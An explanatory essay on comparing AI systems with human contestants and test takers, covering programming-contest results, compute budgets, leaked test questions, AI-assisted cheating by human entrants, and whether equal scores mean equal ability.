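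An overall rating can understate the ability of a system that is improving. Sakana AI changed ALE-Agent between contests, and its rating includes results from older versions. The current version might deserve a higher place than 66th, but one win isn't enough to tell how much higher.

### The AtCoder finals

AtCoder's yearly World Tour Finals compare AI with a much smaller and stronger group, 12 of the world's best competitive programmers. OpenAI entered the heuristic division in 2025 and both divisions in 2026. Problems in the algorithm division have exact solutions, unlike those in the heuristic division.

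| Final | Length | OpenAI's place | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 heuristic | 10 hours | 2nd | Narrow loss |
| 2026 heuristic | Two days | 1st | People might need several more days to catch up |
| 2026 algorithm | 7 hours | 1st | 8,300 points to 4,300 |

In 2025 OpenAI's model led for most of the ten-hour contest, until the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it. The Decoder reports that the model worked without human help and under the same conditions as the finalists. OpenAI did not enter the algorithm division that year because its models weren't good enough, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

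The 2026 heuristic final used a single problem, which the organisers had chosen to favour people. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), contestants had to wait at least five minutes between submissions and could not submit between 22:00 and 08:00. The final ranking used new test inputs and counted only each contestant's last valid submission, so nobody could win by submitting thousands of programs and keeping whichever happened to score best. These rules limit how much a system can learn from the judge, but they don't stop it from testing programs on its own computers.

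OpenAI's system won by a large margin. It is hard to express how large the margin was, because twice the score in a heuristic contest doesn't mean twice the skill. Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the system, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

The algorithm final the next day gave a clearer result. OpenAI's system solved all five problems, including two that none of the human finalists solved. But after two hours it had made several failed attempts at problems D and E, and it solved D only after about three hours. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that in tests on earlier contests the system had usually solved everything in under an hour.

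Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with no internet access and a small harness that scales up computation while the system works. The Decoder does not report how much computation it used. The result is strong evidence that OpenAI could beat the best human programmers in a single day, but it does not show what doing the same would cost another company, or whether contest wins would carry over to that company's own work.

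### Scores at more than one budget

A contest result compares people and a system at a single time limit, and a different limit might have produced a different winner. OpenAI would have won the 2025 heuristic final if the contest had ended a few hours earlier. Researchers can avoid this problem by plotting scores against the time or money spent, with one curve for people and another for AI. The curves show who is ahead at each budget, where one side overtakes the other, and how much each side gains from a larger budget.

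METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published such a comparison in 2024. Its test, RE-Bench, had seven tasks in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. METR scaled the results so that the starting code scored 0 and a strong reference solution scored 1.

With two hours each, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts of which only the best counted, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent. Whether the agents appear better or worse than the experts at this work therefore depends on the total time allowed.

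The models in that study are now two years old, and the AtCoder finals suggest that people now need much longer to overtake AI. They did so late in a ten-hour contest in 2025 but not within two days in 2026, when they would have needed several more days if Psyho's guess is right. RE-Bench used different tasks and less exceptional people, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of the finals. The two finals are easier to compare with each other, though the problems differed and OpenAI may have used much more computation in 2026.

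Hours are a poor measure of an AI system's budget, because one hour can include the work of one copy or of a thousand. The number of attempts, the amount of computation or the cost is more informative. In the IOI results for o1-ioi, going from 50 random submissions per problem to 10,000 raised the score from 156 to 362, or by about 90 points for each tenfold increase. Two results can't show whether the gains were steady, but they must eventually shrink because the maximum score is 600. If they had continued at that rate, another 90 points would have required 100,000 submissions per problem.

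People are usually measured at only one time limit, because contests have a fixed length. Knowing what the IMO contestants could have done with three days, as AlphaProof had, would be useful, but nobody has tested them. RE-Bench is unusual in having measured people, as well as AI systems, at several time limits.

### Matching people or stating the cost

Researchers who want a fair contest argue that AI systems should be tested under the same conditions as people. sragavan99 wants companies to test models in a controlled setting, under published conditions chosen by an outside arbiter. The IOI's scientific committee similarly asks for on-site entries with no room for human intervention. Matched conditions show where a system would rank among the people in a particular contest. Claims to a medal, a rank or a human-scale rating need such conditions because those results are measured against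 what people achieved under the rules.

Organisers can easily give an AI system the same time, submissions, tools and human help as a student, but nobody knows what amount of computation would be equivalent. Limiting each system to one copy would not equalise computation, because one copy of a large model can use more than many copies of a small one. Limiting systems to the energy that a brain uses would exclude nearly all of them and reveal little about what they can do. In practice, organisers leave computation out of the rules, so "the same conditions" does not cover it.

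The alternative is to measure the best that a system can do and report what it cost. Sakana AI did this for ALE-Agent, and defends heavy use of computation as a way to reach the level of top human experts. From its figures, a buyer can see what the system achieves with $1,300 and four hours. Such figures are also more useful for judging risks, because anyone who wants a result enough can pay for more attempts. A test that limited the system to human conditions could miss an ability that many people could afford to use.

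The best result at a stated cost can mislead if the test supplies something that users don't have. o1-ioi scored 362 points with 10,000 submissions, but it depended on the IOI's judge to find its good programs. A programmer without such a judge would have had to choose among them, and OpenAI's selection method scored 213. A report should also give the date of the cost, since the same performance usually gets cheaper, and include failed runs. If a developer spends $1,300 on each of ten contests and wins one, that win cost $13,000.

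The two approaches are compatible, and OpenAI's 2024 announcement used both. It reported 213 points under the contest's rules and 362.14 with more submissions, and stated the limit each time. It did not include how much money or computation either result took, which would have let readers judge whether an ordinary user could already get a gold-medal score.

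## Leaked test questions and AI use among human contestants

A comparison between a model and human contestants is unfair if the model saw the questions during training or if some contestants asked an AI system for the answers, even when both sides had equal time, attempts and tools. Leaked questions raise the model's rank, while AI use among the contestants usually lowers it because the model is then competing partly against other models.

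### How questions leak

Test questions can enter a model's training data in several ways, which researchers call contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists files that contain the test itself, blog posts and teaching materials that explain the solutions, and practice sets with similar questions. Some developers also deliberately add test questions to get a higher score.

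Exact copies of test questions are the easiest to find in training data. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched the training data for three random 50-character strings from each test question. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter AI Snake Oil, points out that this search would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed. It would also miss a published solution that doesn't repeat the question.

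A leak can raise a model's percentile much more than its raw score. Suppose an exam has 100 questions, and human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. A model that can answer 60% of new questions should score at the 50th percentile. If 20 questions leaked and the model gets all of those right, it scores 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. The extra eight points raise it to the 79th percentile because many people score between 60 and 68.

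The effect can be even larger in a contest, because a model can reproduce a memorized solution to a problem it could never have worked out. If only one contestant in a hundred solves that problem, solving it raises the model many places in the ranking and counts as strong evidence of skill in a rating based on problem difficulty.

### Comparing questions from before and after the cutoff

Developers rarely publish their training data, but they often state its cutoff, the date when it ends. Outsiders can then compare a model's accuracy on questions published before and after that date. The newer questions may be harder, so the comparison also needs human results on both sets.

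Suppose a model scores 81% on a 2024 exam, published before the model's training cutoff, and 60% on the 2025 exam, published after it. The 90th percentile among human test takers was 66% in 2024 and 60% in 2025, so without a leak the model should have scored about 66% on the 2024 exam. The harder 2025 exam explains 6 points of the 21-point drop, and contamination is a likely explanation for the other 15.

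The best-known case is GPT-4, whose training data mostly ended in September 2021. In March 2023 the engineer Horace He reported that it solved all ten easy Codeforces problems he tried from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. AI Snake Oil then found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. Easy problems probably did not become that much harder within a week. OpenAI had used recent problems for its published GPT-4 Codeforces result, so that result was not inflated.

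*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on about 8,000 Codeforces problems and counted how often each one appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Among problems from before GPT-4's training cutoff, the model did better on those that appeared more often, even after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count went with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test case. Among later problems, the count made no difference. This is good evidence of contamination, but GitHub counts are only a rough guide to what GPT-4 saw in training, so the 4.5% figure doesn't measure how much contamination inflated GPT-4's overall score.

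*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) used human percentiles, as in the example above, to compare the 2024 and 2025 versions of two American mathematics contests. On AIME, many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 version than expected from their 2025 results. Alibaba's QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher than expected. The differences were much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest that developers may be less likely to train on. AIME 2025 might just have been unusually hard for models in general, but all the models answered the same questions, so that would not explain why QwQ's gap was so much larger than the others.

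*ELABORATION* (2025) also reports a drop in programming performance. GPT-4o solved 50.6% of problems that could have been in its training data and 38.7% of newer ones. On problems of middle difficulty, its success rate fell from 50.5% to 31.7%. The difficulty labels are broad, though, so the newer problems might be harder than older ones with the same label.

Tests of more recent models have found less evidence of leaked questions. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent drop on the newest exams for doctors and dentists, and Zou and colleagues found minimal evidence of contamination in their olympiad problems. *InteractBench* (2026) found no sudden drop for six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but its method could easily hide one because each point on its graph is the average for all problems from a given year onwards. If a model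 solved 80% of the problems in each of four years and 50% in each of the next two, the graph would fall from 70% to 50% in steps of at most 10 points.

Researchers can also keep difficulty equal by giving the same questions to two models with different training cutoffs. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) did this with forecasting questions about the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data ran until January 2025, so it could have seen the outcomes, while GPT-5.1's ended in September 2024. DeepSeek was told to ignore what it knew, but its error was still 0.068 lower than GPT-5.1's, where always answering "50%" gives an error of 0.25. DeepSeek could also be the better forecaster, so the researchers checked whether each model's forecasts got worse for events after its own cutoff.

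Removing leaked questions from a test makes a model's score hard to compare with human scores. GPT-4 scored 163 on the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, but had seen 39% of the questions. It scored 167 on the rest. As The Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* points out, no human has taken that shorter exam, and the removed questions may have been the hardest. The testing organisation could restore the comparison by rescoring people on the remaining questions, if it had their individual answers.

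### What a live contest rules out

If a developer stops changing a model before a contest begins and gives it no internet access, the model can't have trained on that contest's exact questions. Balunovic and colleagues rely on this when they test models within a few hours or days of a contest.

They also found that a new contest can contain old problems. Similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT problem were already online. These were mostly easier problems, and the researchers think the overlap did not affect the overall results.

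A model may also recognise a familiar pattern in a new question. People do this too, which is why contestants practise on old problems, so a test with nothing familiar in it would differ from the one they took. But a model can train on far more old problems than any student could study. AI Snake Oil describes memorisation as a spectrum and argues that a model that has seen many close examples can succeed with shallower reasoning. A good live result therefore suggests that the model will do well in similar contests, but it is weaker evidence of how the model will do on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

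### AI use in rated contests

Codeforces banned the use of AI to solve problems in rated rounds in September 2024. Under the rule MikeMirzayanov announced, contestants may not give an AI system any part of a problem to get code or an explanation of the solution, or ask it to fix a rejected program. They may use it to translate the problem and complete minor pieces of code.

AtCoder has stricter rules for its algorithm contests. It first exempted one of the harder divisions from them, then ended the exemption when models could solve many of that division's easier problems, according to *Generative AI Rule Changes Regarding ARC Div. 1*. *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC Due to Technological Advancement* also banned AI code completion, because AtCoder could not draw a clear line between acceptable suggestions and ones that do the contestant's work.

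Such rules are hard to enforce online, as MikeMirzayanov acknowledges. Codeforces looks for contestants who submit matching code that was not already public, but a model can write a different program for everyone who asks.

The best measurements come from *FAIR* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which covers 336 rated Codeforces contests from 2022 to 2025. The site had removed 2% to 3% of participants for cheating in Divisions 3 and 4, about 1.8% in Division 2, and 0.18% in Division 1. These rates did not jump after the AI rule. They include every kind of detected cheating, so they don't show how many people used AI. Over the same period, a growing share of accepted programs were in Python, and more contestants solved problems at almost perfectly regular intervals. AI use could explain both changes, but Pan and colleagues warn that neither proves a particular person cheated.

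Participants' accounts suggest that cheating can matter more near the top of some rounds. Um_nik, who coordinated Global Round 29, reports that more people solved problem G, worth 4,500 points, than problem F, worth 3,000, and blames AI. Honest contestants saw how many people had solved G, assumed it was easy, and skipped F. Organisers later removed many suspicious solutions, though Um_nik thinks they may also have removed some honest ones.

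The user chenhongrui reported that seven of the top ten in a Division 2 round were caught using AI. After another round, ink65536 (2026) reported in *Goodbye 2025* that they moved from 3,141st place to 3,017th when Codeforces removed suspected cheats. The site therefore removed about 4% of the people ahead of ink65536, though some of those removed may not have used AI.

### The picoCTF security contest

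Results changed more sharply in picoCTF, a yearly online security contest run by Carnegie Mellon University. Teams exploit weaknesses in computer systems to find hidden pieces of text called flags. Kearns, Jones and colleagues analysed six years of the contest's records in *Skill or Shortcut?* (2026). The table shows how the leading teams did.

| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th place | Leading teams finishing within 24 hours |
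|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

Other participants improved too. The average share of participants solving a hard challenge rose from between 5% and 7% in earlier years to more than 18% in 2026. The median time before anyone solved a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes to five. A few very fast teams could explain the shorter time, but the solve rate could only rise this much if many participants changed.

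Kearns and colleagues infer AI use from these measurements, because picoCTF doesn't record which tools people use on their own computers. They say that the challenges had not become easier and that the solutions came too early to result from leaked flags. They also argue that a more talented group of entrants would have raised everyone's performance, whereas returning users improved less than before. This last argument is weak, because they measured improvement by percentile, and stronger newcomers would lower the percentiles of returning users. Still, it seems unlikely that talent alone almost tripled the solve rate in one year.

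The results for returning users are consistent with AI helping some people overtake others. Among 800 people who returned before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their percentile, compared with 41% of the 3,824 who returned after 2023. The later group may have included more casual participants, which would explain part of the difference.

### How AI use shifts the human scale

A contest rating depends on how many people finish ahead, so help for some entrants lowers the others' ratings. Suppose an honest contestant who would have come 100th among thousands comes 200th instead, because 100 people with low-rated accounts used AI undetected. Having twice as many people ahead lowers the contestant's performance rating by at least 120 points under the rating equation given earlier. Their account rating on Codeforces would end up about 30 points too low.

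The loss shrinks as the assisted accounts gain rating points, because the formula then predicts that they will finish ahead. But people can keep opening new accounts. A moderator for Luogu, a Chinese contest site, told Pan and colleagues that cheaters come back with new accounts the week after they are caught.

If these losses add up, the same skill earns a lower rating in 2026 than it did in 2023. One problem-setter, replying to chenhongrui, says his rating on the contest site LeetCode fell from above 3,000 in December 2024 to between 2,500 and 2,600, and he blames AI cheating. This is one person's experience, and his rating may have fallen for other reasons.

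A model rated against recent human results may therefore be underrated. Some entrants who use AI finish above it, and the honest people it beats have lower ratings than they would have had a few years ago. AI use can also lower the difficulty ratings of problems. The same problem-setter says his testers expected one problem to be rated at least 2,600, but it was rated 2,200 after more than 400 people solved it. If AI caused the difference, a model that solves the problem gets too little credit. Other commenters thought the problem was easy, so the testers may have been wrong.

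Problem-setters may also be making contests harder for AI. Some told Pan and colleagues that they replace easy problems that a model can solve at once. Um_nik, however, says the Codeforces rules don't require this, and commenters on the post disagree about whether some coordinators still reject problems that AI can solve.

Cheating can also raise a model's rank. In Global Round 29, some honest contestants lost time on problem G, so a model that worked through the problems in order could have overtaken them. Nobody has measured the total effect on Codeforces ratings. If undetected cheating is about as common as detected cheating, the effect is probably small compared with the differences of several hundred points that the choice of rating method can produce. The change in picoCTF in 2026 was so large that a model's rank no longer shows how it compares with unaided people.

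AI use can distort the test for contamination too. If contestants used AI on the newer questions, those questions look easier than they are, so a model's lower score on them looks like evidence that it had seen the older ones. This should matter little for supervised exams such as AIME.

### Getting clean questions and clean human results

A good comparison between AI and human contestants needs fresh problems and people who worked without AI. Human results from old contests are more trustworthy, but the problems are probably in the training data. Some contestants in new online contests may have used AI, although the problems are fresh.

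Evaluators can keep using human results from before AI could help contestants. The right cutoff date depends on the contestants' level. GPT-4o's Codeforces rating of 808 suggests that in mid-2024 it could help only weak contestants, whereas o3, at 2,724, could have helped almost anyone. But old human results apply only to the questions those people answered, so they are most useful when the questions have stayed secret, as some exam questions do.

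Supervised on-site contests use new problems, and contestants work without AI help. At the ICPC and the IOI, organisers search contestants and give them computers with no internet access. But there are few such contests, and their entrants are much stronger than most programmers. These contests are a good way to rank the best models but can't show where a weaker model stands among ordinary programmers.

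Private questions can cover a wider range of ability, but outsiders can't check the results, and the owners may give only some companies access. Private questions are also expensive. Balunovic and colleagues note that Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributors. Roberts and colleagues expect private questions to stay useful only for a limited time. Researchers also still have to recruit and supervise people to get a human comparison.

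AtCoder is considering another approach for its long heuristic contests, with separate divisions for people who use AI and people who don't, according to its *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC*. People who want to use AI could then do so legitimately, but an online division for unaided people would still depend on their honesty. To rate models against ordinary programmers, researchers could pay a broad sample of people to solve new problems in a supervised room, and test the models before publishing the problems.

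## Whether the same score means the same ability

Suppose a model and a person take the same new exam under the same conditions, and both score 80%. We can infer a good deal from the person's score about how they would do on questions that were not on the exam. People who can solve hard problems can nearly always solve easy ones, so the examiners could leave out most of the easy ones. People who know one drug's side effects have usually studied other drugs too, so a few questions can test a whole subject. Examiners rely on these facts about human learning when they choose questions, but a model learns differently, so its 80% may imply something else about what it can do.

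### Ability, difficulty and the order of questions

Test designers describe such regularities with item response theory, which gives each test taker an ability and each question a difficulty on the same scale. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 95% when it is three units higher. This is the Elo curve with a question in place of the opponent, and one unit equals about 174 rating points. Zheng and colleagues use this curve to rate models on LiveCodeBench Pro, taking each problem's difficulty from Codeforces.

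If the equation is right, a stronger test taker has a better chance on every question, but the order of difficulty is the same for everyone. Two groups can therefore have different average scores and still find the same questions hardest. If the order differs between the groups, no single set of difficulties fits both, and the same total score can reflect different abilities.

The gaps between questions have to match too, not just their order. Psychologists call the full requirement measurement invariance. It means that two test takers with the same ability have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists often check this between groups of people, such as native and non-native speakers. A mathematics question in difficult English would fail the check if non-native speakers did worse on it than native speakers who were equally good at mathematics.

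### Two ways to score 80%

A student and a program could both score 80% on an exam with 80 easy questions, rated 1,200 on the Codeforces scale, and 20 hard ones, rated 2,800. The student could answer all the easy questions and none of the hard ones, while the program answers 64 of the easy questions and 16 of the hard ones, missing a fifth of each.

The equation gives both the student and the program a rating of about 2,120. When two test takers answer the same questions, the best-fitting ability depends only on how many they get right, not which ones. The table shows the results that rating predicts on three other exams, and the results the student and the program would get if they kept answering as before.

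| Next exam | Predicted from the rating | Student | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| All easy questions | 99.5% | 100% | 80% |
| Half easy, half hard | 51% | 50% | 80% |
| All hard questions | 2% | 0% | 80% |

The rating predicts the student's results almost perfectly, but it badly underestimates the program's results on hard questions and overestimates them on easy ones. The program's mistakes may also follow a pattern. If it fails every question that contains a diagram, its results are as regular as the student's, but different questions are hard for it.

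Zheng and colleagues write that their method rates a model that solves many easy problems below one that solves fewer but harder ones, even if their pass rates are equal. This is true when the models face different problems, but the method gives the same rating to models with equal pass rates on the same problems, as it does here.

### Four Spanish exams

Spain holds yearly exams for entry to specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) gave 839 multiple-choice questions from the January 2026 exams to 12 configurations of AI models. These were GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with two prompts. The best configuration, GPT-5.2 at high effort, answered 94.8% correctly. The average candidate answered 65% correctly in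 medicine, 56% in nursing and 61% in pharmacy.

For 828 of the questions, the researchers could compare the share of candidates who answered correctly with the share of configurations that did. The rank correlation between the two was 0.40, where 1 means the questions fall in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Without ties, a correlation of 0.40 means that if you pick two questions at random, the one people find harder is also harder for the models about 64% of the time.

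In this study, though, most pairs of questions are tied, because all 12 configurations answered the same 668 of the 828 questions correctly. Ties can lower the correlation even when people and models share one scale of difficulty. García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore simulated the correlation that a shared scale would produce. They set each question's difficulty from the candidates' results and gave all the models the same advantage over people, just large enough to reproduce the models' average score. The simulated correlation was 0.63 on average, and none of the 2,000 simulations gave one as low as 0.40.

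The mismatch also shows up in individual questions. On 147 questions, every configuration was right but fewer than half of the candidates were. The simulation predicted about 51 such questions. The models' advantage alone can't explain the difference, because the simulation already includes it. Some questions must have been much easier for the models than the human results suggest.

These figures may overstate the mismatch. In the simplest item-response model, test takers' answers are independent once their abilities and the question's difficulty are fixed. But six of the 12 configurations are the same model, GPT-5.2, and probably tend to miss the same questions. That would make the models' success rates a noisier measure of difficulty, lower the correlation, and raise the number of questions that all 12 get right. The models also received the nursing and pharmacy questions that had images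 without those images, which made these questions harder for them than for the candidates. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and they say their simulation rules out only one kind of shared scale.

Some results suggest similarities between models and people. On average, the models correctly answered 72% of the tenth of questions that candidates found hardest, and 100% of the easiest tenth. When a model was wrong, it chose the most popular wrong answer among candidates 64% of the time, compared with the 65% expected if it had picked wrong answers in the same proportions as they did. This doesn't prove that models and candidates share misconceptions, since a well-written wrong answer may attract anyone who doesn't know the right one.

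### Ratings by type of problem

Programming problems show in more detail where the order of difficulty differs. Olympiad medallists sorted LiveCodeBench Pro's 584 problems by the main skill each needs. Knowledge-heavy problems need standard techniques and long, careful code, while logic-heavy problems need step-by-step derivation. Observation-heavy problems have short solutions that depend on spotting one key fact, such as a repeating pattern in who wins a game.

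In early 2025, models did well on the first two types, but most had ratings below 1,500 on several kinds of observation-heavy problem, including game theory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had an overall rating of 2,116, but its rating was above grandmaster level on dynamic programming and two other topics and around 1,500 on interactive problems, in which a program must exchange messages with the judge. Zheng and colleagues found that people's ratings vary less between topics. This is partly because the difficulty ratings come from human results. If people generally find a topic hard, its problems get higher ratings, so the average person's rating on the topic stays about the same.

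Raw pass rates would have hidden the differences between topics, or even reversed them. o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems that use "two pointers", a simple way of scanning a list, and only 37% of those that need a segment tree, a more complicated data structure. But the segment-tree problems were much harder for people, and after allowing for difficulty, the model's rating was 1,923 on two pointers and 2,495 on segment trees. Both ratings are rough, because the benchmark has only 22 two-pointer problems and 38 segment-tree problems, but the 572-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

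Contestants with similar ratings can also fail for different reasons. The medallists examined 125 rejected programs from OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 from people at about its level. The model's programs had 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in the logic of the code. They also had 45 more failures on the examples printed in the problem, but this is weaker evidence of a difference in ability, because people could run their programs before submitting them and o3-mini couldn't.

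Models' ratings also fell in the newest contests, with Gemini 2.5 Pro losing nearly 600 points. People seldom lose that much in a few rounds. Zheng and colleagues suspect that problem-setters had started to choose problems that exploit the models' weaknesses. If they are right, a contest can become much harder for models while staying about as hard for people, which could not happen if problems had the same order of difficulty for both. Contestants' use of AI could also have contributed by lowering the problems' difficulty ratings.

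Models have improved greatly since then. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) lists LiveCodeBench Pro ratings of 2,393 for GPT-5.2, 2,439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2,887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A contestant rated 2,887 should solve about a third of problems rated 3,000, whereas in early 2025 no model solved any problem above that level. On LiveCodeBench, an easier benchmark with a similar name, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 90.5% by September 2026, and Vals AI has stopped testing new models for its *LiveCodeBench* (2026) leaderboard because scores are so close to the maximum. But Google DeepMind gives only one rating per model, so its figures don't show whether models are still weak at observation-heavy problems.

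### Easy questions that strong models miss

The Spanish study found no question that at least 80% of candidates answered correctly but most configurations got wrong. This is weak evidence that such questions are rare, because the simulation with a shared scale also predicted none, and exams for health professionals contain few questions that test everyday perception. To find such questions, researchers at Google collected 544 prompts that people can solve with common sense or by looking carefully (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity’s First Exam*). One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

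The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to succeed consistently across a whole family, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Random errors would account for much of this drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. But the lower figure is the relevant one for anyone who wants to automate a task that has to work every time.

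The remaining errors are surprising given what else these models can do. In the item-response equation, a 97% success rate puts a test taker only about 600 rating points above the question. Someone who can win an international programming contest should be much further above a question about coffee mugs. People also make careless mistakes, and a fair comparison would count those. But carelessness would not explain why 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models were in visual perception. Extra reasoning also helped much less there than it did with text and symbols.

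These percentages overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so a random sample of easy questions would give higher scores. The benchmark does show that models that do very well on hard tests can still fail easy questions. An examiner who assumed that a model that can answer hard questions can also answer easy ones would miss these failures.

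### The case against human tests

Some researchers conclude that human tests are the wrong instrument for AI altogether. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare giving AI these tests to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

Their argument has two main steps. First, designers fit a psychological test to a particular population. They write questions meant to reflect a trait, give them to a sample of people, and keep the ones whose answers vary together as expected. The link between answers and trait is therefore a finding about that population and may not hold for another. Even among people, nobody would use the SAT, an American university admission test, to assess young children. Second, the trait itself may not apply to models.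 Psychologists defined human personality from differences in how people think, feel and behave, and models may differ from each other in other ways.

An IQ score is a human-relative rating, usually with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 among people of the same age. It is informative because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, so a short test can predict a wide range of performance. Sühr and colleagues cite a 2024 study that gave language models a standard IQ test, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, in Chinese. One task is to repeat a list of digits from memory. The longest list a person can repeat indicates how much they can hold in mind at once. A language model has the digits in its input and can copy them, so a perfect result would raise its IQ score but provide almost no evidence about its other abilities.

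Sühr and colleagues also object that many such studies could hardly have failed to find humanlike scores. On a personality questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, human averages are close to the middle. Because some statements are scored in reverse, a model that gives the same answer to everything also ends up near the middle and looks human. A better test would look at the pattern of answers. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) set out such a test and found that the questionnaires do not measure the same trait in models as in people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports, in a summary of earlier studies, that three models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites.

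Correlations between AI "intelligence" tests do not solve the problem either, since the tests might all be measuring how much computation went into training. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to define traits that distinguish models and build tests for them. They admit that this raises hard questions, such as whether a model counts as one individual or a population, and what a representative sample of models would be when thousands derive from a few originals.

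They accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, but they object to reading a score as a measurement of a human trait. The objection is persuasive for IQ and personality tests but has less force for a medical or programming test. The statement that a model answered 95% of a set of medical questions correctly doesn't depend on any hidden trait, and it would be true even if the model had nothing in common with a doctor. The problem arises when someone uses the 95% to predict other results.

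### How well human difficulty predicts model errors

Human tests provide some information about a machine, although the comparison with a heart-rate monitor suggests they provide none. In most studies, the questions people find hard are also harder for models, though the relationship is only moderate. The correlation in the Spanish exams, for example, was 0.40. *RIDE* (2025), a paper on making mathematics problems more difficult for AI, found a correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings and the average accuracy of models. The sign is negative because accuracy falls as difficulty rises.

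*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) used questions from two American exams, one for doctors and one for physician assistants. It correlated each question's difficulty for humans with the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer. The best correlations were 0.33 for the doctors' exam and 0.39 for the physician assistants' exam. On the latter exam, the correlation was at most 0.27 when the model's answers were recorded only as right or wrong. That kind of record treats a confident answer and a lucky guess alike, so studies that use it probably understate how closely difficulty for models matches difficulty for people.

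The evidence is weaker in other subjects. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) used questions from a national assessment of American school students and found mostly low correlations, few of them statistically significant. Models also seem poor at predicting which questions people find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models' estimates of the difficulty of medical, mathematics and reading test questions agreed more with each other than with students' results.

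The answer also depends on which models the researchers choose. *RankLLM* (2026) estimated the difficulty of questions from the results of many models and asked 20 people which questions were harder. The two rankings agreed 90% of the time when the models varied widely in size, but only 39% to 64% of the time when the models were similar in size. This is probably because similar models succeed and fail on many of the same questions, which leaves little information about the questions' order of difficulty. The 90% agreement is encouraging, but it is with people's opinions about difficulty, which can differ from how often people actually fail.

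Together, these studies suggest that how hard people find a task is a useful first guide to whether a model will fail at it. A model that solves harder problems than another is probably also better at easier ones of the same kind. But human difficulty is too unreliable a guide to replace testing, especially for images and other material that people find easy.

### What a matching score does support

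*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "human-level" systems, which are as accurate as people, from "human-like" ones, which also make similar errors and are unsure about similar things. A matching score is evidence only that a system is human-level, and only if the human score comes from testing people, because people don't always agree with the official answers. In the paper's study, 117 people answered questions from nine AI tests, mostly about social and moral judgement, and matched the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average. A model that scored 95% on those tests would be better than people at predicting the official answers, but wouldn't necessarily have better judgement.

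If the answer key is sound, a model that matches people's score on a test should also match them on more questions of the same kind. For example, if a model and a group of pharmacists both score 80% on a random sample of questions from a large collection, both should score about 80% on the rest, as long as the conditions stay the same and the questions haven't leaked. This prediction doesn't depend on how the model gets its answers or which ones it gets wrong. It may be all a user needs, for instance if the job consists of answering such questions.

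A model's score relative to people depends on the mix of questions, as the example of the student and the program showed. To predict results on a different mix, evaluators need to know how the model's success rate changes with the type of question and with how hard the questions are for people. They can compare the model's success rates with those the item-response equation predicts for a person with the same total score. In the earlier comparison of o3's contest results with the Elo formula's predictions, for example, o3's success rate fell less steeply with difficulty than a person's would. Its rating therefore understated its chances on hard problems and slightly overstated them on easy ones.

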